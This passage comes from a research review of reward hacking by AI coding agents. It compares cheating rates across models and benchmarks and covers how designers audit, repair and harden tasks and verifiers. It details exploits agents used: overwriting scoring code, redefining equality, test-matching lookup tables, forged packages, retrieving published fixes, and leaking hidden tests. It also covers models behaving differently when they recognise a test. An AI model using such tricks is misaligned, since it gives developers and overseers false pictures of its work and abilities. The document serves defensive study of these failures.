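Thaman's results differ by developer in a similar way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used exploits in 3.9% of cases, while the later Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used none on the standard tasks. At OpenAI, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. METR, a group that evaluates frontier systems, had also caught o3 cheating. Differences in ability cannot explain the contrast between developers, because Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 87.9%.

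An audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found the opposite trend for Anthropic's models. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how Cursor used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real software repairs. Opus 4.8 ran at its highest effort setting, and in 63% of its successful attempts it retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history, which included changes made after the bug report.

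Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, started below Opus 4.8 and lost 20.7 points, the most of any model in the comparison. Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate that loss, although it does promote its own private benchmark as an alternative.

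The audit covered more models on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The table gives the points each model lost under the restrictions. A dash means Jain gives no figure.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
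| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

The loss from blocking the web grew with each new Claude version but not between the two GPT versions. Within a version, it tended to be largest at the top effort settings, though not consistently. These losses are an imperfect measure of cheating, because blocking also cuts an agent off from documentation that an honest programmer would use.

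Combining the two SWE-bench Pro results gives an estimate of how much Opus 4.8 needed the answers it retrieved. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, retrieved fixes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. Its score fell by only 14 points when it had no access to them, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. A shortage of honest solutions therefore cannot be the main reason it looked up fixes, and doing so was probably just easier.

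In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates were for OpenAI and Anthropic models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It also places open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

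Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but it differs from writing code to fool a test. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models.

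### Comparing the results

| Study | What varied | What counted as hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Model | Gap between visible and held-out pass rates | Smaller for stronger models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of search steps | Same gap | Persisted; the worst gaps often grew |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning training | An unintended action that scores well | Rose 32–170% in four pairs |
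| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort | An unintended action that scores well | Rose slightly |
| Thaman | Training after the shared base | Six kinds of exploit in the agent's log | 0.6% against 13.9% |
| Thaman | Difficulty of the task | Six kinds of exploit in the agent's log | Rose for all 13 models |
| Thaman | Protection of the test system | Six kinds of exploit in the agent's log | Fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |
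| Zhong and colleagues | Model | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Generally higher for stronger models, but lower for newer Claude models |
| Roth and colleagues | Difficulty of the game | Using a planted loophole | Rose for most models |
| Roth and colleagues | How well hidden the loophole was | Reading a planted answer | Fell as it became harder to reach |
| Jain | Model version | Points lost without the web and project history | Rose across Claude versions, not across GPT versions |
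| Gray Swan | Model | Share of runs with any of several kinds of cheating | Lowest for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models |

If two models are equally inclined to cheat, the weaker one will tend to look more like a cheat on SpecBench, because failing to combine features produces a large gap. It will tend to look more honest on the impossible tasks, because it is less able to find a way past the tests. Zhao's and Zhong's opposite trends are therefore compatible.

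Task difficulty matters for the same reason. A model that can easily solve a benchmark's tasks has little reason to look for shortcuts, so its low rate of taking them may not carry over to harder work. This could explain some of the recent models' low rates on Gray Swan's tracker. But the Cursor audit weakens this explanation, since Opus 4.8 often took a shortcut it did not need.

Training against cheating probably explains much of the difference between developers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to fit particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this. A developer that finds such behaviour can fix the rewards or penalise the behaviour in the next model. This would explain why cheating rose after reasoning training in open models but is low in recent commercial models, even though they also went through a great deal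 of reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation because the developers do not release their training environments.

Such training may also reduce only some kinds of cheating. Newer Claude models were less likely to tamper with tests or exploit contradictory ones, but in Cursor's audit they were more likely to look up published fixes. One possible reason is that programmers normally search for existing fixes, and doing so counts as cheating only because the benchmark is meant to measure something else. Newer agents may also be better at searching. Roth and colleagues also found that some loopholes were exploited far more than others. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of its runs.

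Detection can also lag behind the models. In Thaman's audit of 50 flagged runs, the automatic rules were right in 47, but Thaman warns that they may miss new strategies. Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, so a fixed set of rules could show a decline in cheating when the cheating has only become harder to recognise.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few cases where a model wrote that it might be in an evaluation, but they could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. Tests that a model can recognise may therefore overstate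 how well it behaves in use.

Awareness can also increase cheating. In one of Cursor's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019, but its copy of the program already had the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and advises considering such results alongside the evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. The same caution applies to the 0.8% that Gray Swan measured for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

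## Tasks and training environments checked before use, and what agents found afterwards

Designers often look for loopholes in a task before they use it, because a low cheating rate means more when the task has few of them. They read the task's code, ask people to attempt it, or run existing agents on it. Few designers publish a list of the loopholes they caught, and most of the evidence concerns those that agents found later.

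### METR's tasks and o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) covers tasks that METR's staff had tested on people and language-model agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. OpenAI's o3 still found loopholes in several of them. It replaced scoring code with a version that always gave full marks, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, and retrieved a correct answer that the scorer had already computed.

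The tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and HCAST, a set covering a wider range of software tasks, many of them graded only as pass or fail. A pre-release version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run.

METR suggests that this gap is partly due to the agent being able to read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. This fits Zhong and colleagues' result on their impossible tasks, where hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software.

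METR also searched for cheating more thoroughly on RE-Bench than on HCAST. On RE-Bench, its staff read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where a suspiciously high score had revealed a hack. On HCAST, they relied on another model to flag runs for review. In a set of older runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model and the check for high scores caught the same two cases of cheating. The model alone caught two more, and the check alone caught one more. METR therefore warns that its counts may be far too low.

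METR does not list the loopholes its trials caught, so the share they caught is unknown. Trials with people may reveal little about what an agent will do. METR paid its human testers more for higher scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Trials with older agents can miss loopholes that a stronger one finds. Rajan's two attackers showed this, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns of it. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models.

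### Telling the model not to cheat

In one RE-Bench task, the agent must speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained model almost identical to a reference copy. It can exploit a loophole by submitting the reference copy without training anything. METR added different instructions to the task's prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

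| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, these percentages represent 14 to 19 runs. None differs enough from the original 16 runs to rule out chance, so there is no good evidence that any of the instructions helped.

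o3 could sometimes identify its own cheating as contrary to what the user wanted. When METR showed o3 one of its cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended.

A small outside replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 cheated on the same task in all ten runs, as judged by a language model. Telling o3 explicitly that it was not allowed to copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. But when the researcher rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

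Ten runs per prompt is very few, although Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which also threatened failure, had a similar effect on a larger scale. The replication also shows that foreseeing a loophole is not enough to prevent its use. The researcher knew exactly which shortcut o3 would take and prohibited it by name but did not block it, and o3 kept using it.

### METR's later results

METR's later figures vary widely between models and tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite its finding that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on RE-Bench and HCAST combined. According to METR's report on February and March 2026, quoted by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test set, using elaborate methods to extract grading material from the test software.

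The 80% counts attempts, including failed ones, and applies to one set of tasks, so it is not a general cheating rate for Opus 4.6. It does show that a low rate on other tasks guarantees little, since Thaman had recorded no exploits by the slightly older Opus 4.5 on his standard tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it gave no percentage. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

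METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
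| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. The loopholes that remained in the tasks changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR also cautions that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect cheating rates.

Rogero recounts that in some tests in 2026, agents broke into outside companies' systems. No review of a task's own files would cover that route.

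### Avalon-M1's training environments

Loopholes matter more in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for using them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning used reinforcement learning to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and games. The researchers audited environments before launch and again every one to three days, using records of the agents' runs.

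Each of these later rounds covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The researchers searched for warning signs, such as an agent reading the grader's files or downloading from a code-hosting site. They also looked for large groups of sessions with the same score, which often meant that a constant answer earned that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

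Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table lists the flaws they classed as reward hacks and the number of environments that needed at least one fix for each type. Some environments appear in several rows.

| Type of flaw | What went wrong | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback or error messages contained answers, grading criteria or names of hidden tests | 60 |
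| Constant answers | Always giving the same answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch called an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solution | The agent could find the solution in files, version history or online | 14 |
| Reward design | For example, passive play earned as much as active play | 11 |
| Lookup table | The program stored the outputs for known tests | 2 |

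Many of the 305 fixes repaired ordinary faults, such as crashes that ended a session (49 environments) and broken or wrongly graded tasks (34), rather than closing loopholes. Some corrected the hardening itself, because it had blocked legitimate programs.

Zarov and colleagues report that they first found many of the classes of flaw in the agents' runs, not in code review. They call the policy "the most thorough auditor". They don't say how many flaws the audits before launch caught, so the audits' hit rate can't be calculated. They also added many environments during training and don't describe how thoroughly they reviewed these before use.

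### Loopholes that designers had foreseen

In two of the Avalon-M1 cases, someone had predicted the loophole and built a defence, but the defence failed.

In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. They could see the test programs, and the machine contained a standard compiler that the task needed for its final steps, so they could build the kind of lookup table that Codex had built on SpecBench. To check for this, the environment regraded each submission on copies of the test programs with different names and spacing.

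One agent built a table that identified the programs by features those alterations left unchanged. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. The researchers then also altered the programs' structure without changing their behaviour, and the table failed to match 98.6% of the new copies. They think the only complete fix is to generate new programs for each submission.

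In another environment, the task was to write a database server from scratch in Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that just launched a server written in Python. A sandbox, a restricted space for running untrusted programs, should have prevented this, but it had never worked. It could not start with the permissions available, and the grader silently ran submissions without it. The researchers now check the source code and the build before running the program.

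These cases make any hit rate for design review harder to interpret. A reviewer who wrote "agents may use a lookup table" would have named a real loophole, but an agent could still exploit it.

Loopholes that reward a constant answer are easier to find beforehand, because a designer can submit that answer and check the score. In one environment, where agents had to write a graphics driver, 93% of the visible cases in one category expected the driver to report failure. Drivers that always reported failure there reached total scores of 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of that came from doing so. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that printing "error" earned.

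A scoring formula can also block one trivial strategy and reward another. One environment gave agents groups of valid and invalid cryptographic examples to tell apart. Let a be the share of valid examples that a program accepts and b the share of invalid ones that it rejects. The score for each group was proportional to

a × b.

A program that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns nothing. A program that flips a coin has a = b = 1/2 on average, so it earns about a quarter of the available points. A simulated guesser of this kind would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. The researchers list a standard alternative, Youden's J:

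J = a + b − 1.

This gives zero to the constant answer and the coin flip, and 1 to a perfect program. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that empty, constant, always-pass and always-fail submissions score close to zero. Anyone can run these checks before training starts, without guessing which exploit an agent will find.

### When one fix moves the cheating elsewhere

Several of the environments gave agents a bug from a real software project and asked them to fix it. In two of them, the copy of the project included its later history, where an agent could find the official fix, so the researchers removed that history. In one audit after that change, agents in the OpenSWE environment downloaded the project or the official fix from the web in 24 of 66 sessions.

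The 24 sessions that downloaded the project or fix earned an average reward of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05, so the downloading sessions collected about 87% of all the reward. Because honest solutions were scarce, the model was mostly learning to look up the answer in this environment. In a similar environment, 11 of the 19 perfect rewards went to sessions that had fetched material from the network.

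Some tasks require downloads, so the researchers restricted network access with rules for individual sites and types of request instead of disconnecting every environment. The rules took effect before the agent's first command. The researchers found that even ordinary software registries could supply a later version of the project that included the fix, so the rules had to exclude those versions too.

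Beigi and colleagues saw the same displacement when they closed two of three planted loopholes midway through training. Zarov and colleagues conclude that lasting fixes enforce the property the designer wants, such as a program being written from scratch, rather than just blocking the route the last agent took. The successful fixes in the evolutionary cases also enforced the property the designer wanted.

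Zarov's team reports no cheating rates over time, so the Avalon-M1 audits cannot show whether agents cheated more often as training made them stronger. The model was also deliberately not a frontier one, so these flaws are the ones a fairly modest optimizer could find.

### A controlled test of repair during training

METR suggested in 2025 that developers who catch a model cheating in training should patch the scoring code rather than punish the model, because punishment might teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against several others in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*.

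One study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of both honest and cheating solutions, then ran 160 steps of reinforcement learning on 256 coding tasks with eight families of planted loopholes. Automatic checks examined what each passing program did when it ran. If a program looked suspicious, a larger model wrote a repair for the task. The repair took effect only if it preserved the original specification, made the exploit fail and still accepted a known good solution. The program that had triggered the repair kept its reward, so the model gained nothing at that step by hiding its cheating.

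The table compares this with other responses. The last column gives the share of 120 unseen tasks that the trained model solved correctly at least once in eight tries.

| Response to suspected cheating | Cheating over the whole run | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise it when a model that reads the reasoning and code flags it | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
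| Penalise it when the automatic checks flag it | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the suspicious run when updating the model | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task and others like it | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repair nearly eliminated cheating, and penalising or ignoring suspicious runs worked almost as well when the same automatic checks identified them. The main advantage of repair was that the model learned more, although with 120 test tasks the difference between repairing and ignoring was only just statistically significant.

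METR's concern about punishment did apply to the monitor that read the model's reasoning. After step 67, this monitor caught less than 1% of the cheating. Removing tasks failed because 251 of the 256 were gone by step 55, which left almost nothing to train on.

Without intervention, cheating stayed rare for about 50 steps and rose sharply around step 72, a late onset like the one in Beigi's experiment. Lu and colleagues argue that hardening an environment before training misses loopholes that appear only as the model improves, and they report that repairing it during training worked better than repairing it beforehand. But they planted the loopholes themselves and wrote checks for those kinds, so the near-zero cheating rate does not show how many unfamiliar loopholes the method would catch.

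### The repair of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI and Reflection AI have since reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which Cursor found Opus 4.8 looking up published fixes (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They ran several rounds of automated audits, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks flagged in the final round. The teams repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together about two-thirds of the original set, which left 642 tasks in the new version.

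When engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original task or the official fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. The change went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The table counts each of the 480 tasks once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading set-up or environment | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
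| Tests require something the instruction never states | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Incomplete solutions may pass |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The main problem in 403 of the 480 tasks (84%) was that a correct solution could fail. Only 34 tasks were classed as having insufficient tests, the category closest to a loophole.

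The methods partly explain this. In one audit, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the official fix without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. In another, strong agents attempted every task, and a language model examined each failed attempt to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This audit found 39 faulty tasks that the comparison of documents had missed, but because it examined only failures, it could not find wrong patches that passed. An earlier automated round looked for reward hacking, but Dan and colleagues don't report its findings separately. Engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired the other by adding one check.

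The teams also closed other loopholes by changing how they run the benchmark. During the review, a frontier model copied official solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Agents can now connect only to the model itself while they work.

Closing the network also shifted some of the cheating to a different method. A few agents that could no longer download a software package forged one outside the patch they submitted. The forged packages worked in the agent's own workspace, where the old set-up graded solutions. The new set-up applies the patch to a clean copy of the task, which lacks the forged packages, so the solution fails.

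### The attack after the repair

Rajan then attacked the repaired benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stronger of the two attackers in his main experiment. He sampled 100 of the 642 tasks, spread across the software projects. The attacker tried each task twice, once with only the information an ordinary agent gets and once when it could also read the tests. A patch counted as a hack only if it passed the benchmark's tests but failed an additional test that the official fix passed.

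The attacker broke 23 of the 100 tasks. One task required code that rewrites database queries, but the passing patch contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two arguments in the tests. Passing patches for another 35 tasks may also have been wrong, but Rajan's checks were inconclusive. The share of tasks this attacker could break is therefore between 23% and 58%. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan produced a new test that blocks the confirmed exploit and accepts the official fix.

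Rajan did not run this attack on the original 731 tasks, so no before-and-after comparison exists for it. His 57.8% rate on SWE-bench Verified can't serve as a baseline because it comes from a different benchmark, where the attacker could propose up to three patches per task and saw part of the official fix. *TestJack* (2026) covers the original SWE-bench Pro, but it audits 751 runs that had already passed and does not attack the tasks. The only before-and-after figure is the fall from 351 to 237 when the teams blocked GitHub. It shows the effect of closing the network, but not whether the other repairs made the tests harder to fool.

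If Rajan's sample is representative, the review caught roughly 19% of the tasks with weak tests. It identified 34 tasks with insufficient tests, and the sample implies that about 148 of the 642 remaining tasks are open to this attacker. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 14% to 25%, and the estimate would fall to 8% if all 35 unsettled tasks turned out to be hackable. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers' category and Rajan's definition describe the same kind of flaw, which is only approximately true. Reviewers may have noticed weak tests in tasks they filed under another defect. Most of their effort went into making the benchmark fair to correct solutions, so a review aimed at loopholes might have done better.

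The same attack broke only 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. According to *TestJack*, DeepSWE's designers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, whereas those in SWE-bench Pro come from existing projects. Developers who test their own changes may have less reason to guard against a solver who wants to fool the tests. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause of the difference.

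Rajan also checked ordinary submissions to DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models, he confirmed only 12, or 0.9%, as wrong. He had first excluded the tasks he already knew to be faulty, and he counted a patch as wrong only when three separate reviews by language models agreed. *TestJack*, with different models and a different rule, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined. Such a large gap on one benchmark means any hit rate will depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a flaw.

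## Automated attacks on a verifier before it is used

Designers can also look for loopholes by attacking a verifier before they use it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair verifiers. A language model tries to fool a task's verifier, a second copy of the model patches the loopholes it exploited, and the attacker tries again. Both roles use a fairly weak model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers then test the repaired verifiers against stronger models, because designers preparing tasks for next year's agents can attack their verifiers only with this year's models.

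### Separation, attack and repair

Many exploits require access to the grading process, for example to replace the program that runs the tests. Zeng and colleagues block this access before any attack begins. They run the task's reference solution in a throwaway copy of the workspace and list the files it changes as the expected outputs. Grading then happens in a fresh sandbox that receives only the files on that list.

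The first version of the list usually covers the whole working directory, which can leave a loophole. In a task about an Astropy bug, for example, an agent could still submit its own versions of the tests with its work, and the sandbox would run them.

In each round of the loop, the attacker has three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If it earns the reward, a judge model decides whether it cheated or solved the problem. The repairer studies the successful attack and can change the verifier, the workspace or the list of outputs. The attacker then tries to beat the repaired version in the next round. The loop normally ends when all three attempts fail, and it runs for at most 15 rounds.

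A repairer could defeat every attack by making the verifier reject everything, so each patch has to pass three checks. A reviewing model turns down patches that weaken a real test or change what the task requires. The patched verifier must still accept stored honest solutions. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier must complete the task.

The fresh solver can catch mistakes that the stored solutions miss. On a task to build an image classifier, one patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver's program relied on a file that the patch had dropped from the list. The check rejected the patch, and the repairer restored the file. An earlier version of the loop, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, sometimes checked patches only against the reference solution. The repairer then blocked a legitimate way of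 compiling GPU code along with the real exploits.

When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved the tasks honestly in only 71.2% of attempts, compared with 91.2% when the checks were in place.

The attacker can read the verifier's code but not edit it. This access helps compensate for its being a weaker model, because a stronger model might infer a flaw from outside that a weaker one would notice only in the code. To test this, the researchers ran the loop without giving the attacker the code. In the final test, Opus 5 could read the code and broke the repaired tasks in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1% when the attacker in the loop had also had the code.

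### The test against stronger models

The main test used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs for agents. After Luna hardened the tasks, three stronger models tried to cheat on each one three times. The table gives the share of attempts in which Opus 5 cheated successfully under three conditions, and the share in which it solved the task when asked to work honestly.

| State of the tasks | Cheating unaided | Cheating with published exploit patterns | Cheating with the verifier's code | Honest solutions |
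|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Attack and repair only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation and repair were about equally useful on their own against an unaided attacker, but neither helped much against an attacker with the code until they were combined. This is probably because an agent with access to the grading process can bypass a well-written test, while an isolated verifier still accepts bad work if its tests check too little.

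The published exploit patterns helped Opus 5 on the original tasks, but after separation it did worse with the patterns than without. All eight involve tampering with software used for grading, so Opus 5 probably wasted attempts on exploits that separation had blocked. A list of known exploits can therefore go out of date when the design changes.

The other two attackers also did worse after hardening. When they had the verifier's code, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 82.4% to 49.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 83.3% to 40.2%. Their honest solve rates changed by no more than two percentage points.

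These rates are averages over attempts. Opus 5 still broke 18 of the 102 tasks at least once in three unaided attempts, and 73 when it had the verifier's code. A model in reinforcement learning does not normally see that code, but it makes far more than three attempts and learns from each success, so the unaided figure may understate how many tasks a model would break during training. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks.

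The results on two other sets were mixed. On 155 tasks from SETA, an automatically generated collection of command-line jobs, Opus 5's unaided success fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On 53 tasks from KernelBench, where agents write fast GPU programs, its unaided success fell from 93.1% to zero, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with the code.

The method is also limited to tasks that the weaker model can solve, since a patch takes effect only after a fresh solver completes the task. This check would reject every patch for tasks that only future models can do, which are the tasks designers would most like to protect. Another weakness is that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the three attackers, also judged which attacks counted as cheating.

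### Repeated repair against a single repair

To test whether the loop works only because it collects many attacks, Zeng and colleagues made up to 45 attempts on each separated task, the same maximum as the loop's 15 rounds of three. They then gave the repairer up to 15 successful attacks at once. After this single repair, with the usual checks on the patch, Opus 5 with the code succeeded in 83.3% of its attack attempts, compared with 63.1% after the loop. Without the checks, its success rate after a single repair fell to 72.5%, but the rate for honest solutions also fell, to 83.0%.

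The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair $0.24, so extra effort may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the loop had already lowered the rate to 76.8% after two rounds, with at most six attempts per task. The other 13 rounds lowered it by only another 14 points.

The Astropy task shows what the extra rounds add. After the repairer stopped agents from submitting their own tests, the attacker disabled a library function that the real tests used to compare numbers. The repairer wrote a separate comparison function, which the next attack overwrote while the tests were running. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and each led to another repair. The single repair left the library function exposed. Opus 5, given the code, broke that version in all three attempts and the loop's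 final version in none.

On one KernelBench task, a program returned correct results when the verifier checked them, but wrong results that took less computation when the verifier measured speed. The repairer made the verifier check the timed results as well. With that easier exploit closed, the attacker needed another, so it computed the answer once and reused it. This worked because every timed run had the same input.

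### How many tasks have exploitable verifiers

In a separate audit, Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line jobs without seeing the verifiers' code. The models broke 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms. Some tasks had several independent loopholes. For example, the verifier for a task that required a working virtual display accepted fake software packages, a fake process or a fake program that printed the expected answer.

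*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes an automated scanner that found working exploits in all ten agent benchmarks tested. The exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

These audits show that an agent can break a verifier when asked to. Designers also want to know which flaws a model will exploit during training, and several groups have tried to predict this.

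### Fuzzing verifiers

Fuzzing means feeding a program many awkward inputs to find the ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed programs that check mathematical answers, commands to software tools, and code. Each had a strict version and one with planted faults, such as accepting the right number anywhere in an answer or treating printed text as a correct result. The faulty versions accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong commands and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates do not measure how common such faults are in practice, because Ray planted the faults and designed the inputs to expose them.

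Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with his stricter rules, so it is not clearly a bug. A checker built on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. The third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong commands because it could not read any of them. A verifier can therefore look safe in a fuzzing test just because it can read few of the inputs.

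Nobody knows whether training would have exploited these flaws, because Ray did not train a language model. Instead, he ran two simple optimizers that chose among fixed answer templates. With the faulty mathematics checker, one optimizer ended with an average reward of 0.97 out of 1, although only 17% of its answers were right. The templates already included the exploits, so the optimizer did not have to discover them.

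### A probe audit with recorded predictions

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) did train models, and recorded many of its predictions beforehand. The experiments used access rules of the kind that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A computer can check them all and determine exactly which features were responsible for any decision. The model had to explain a decision, and its true score depended on whether it cited the responsible features and left out the irrelevant ones.

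The researchers then built flawed verifiers and audited them without using the model they were going to train. For each of 60 requests, they prepared six kinds of explanation, including a faithful one, one that cited every feature, and one that gave only the decision. They measured how often a verifier ranked such texts wrongly. For a pair in which text A is truly better than text B, the selection error is

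P(B scores higher) + ½ × P(A and B score the same).

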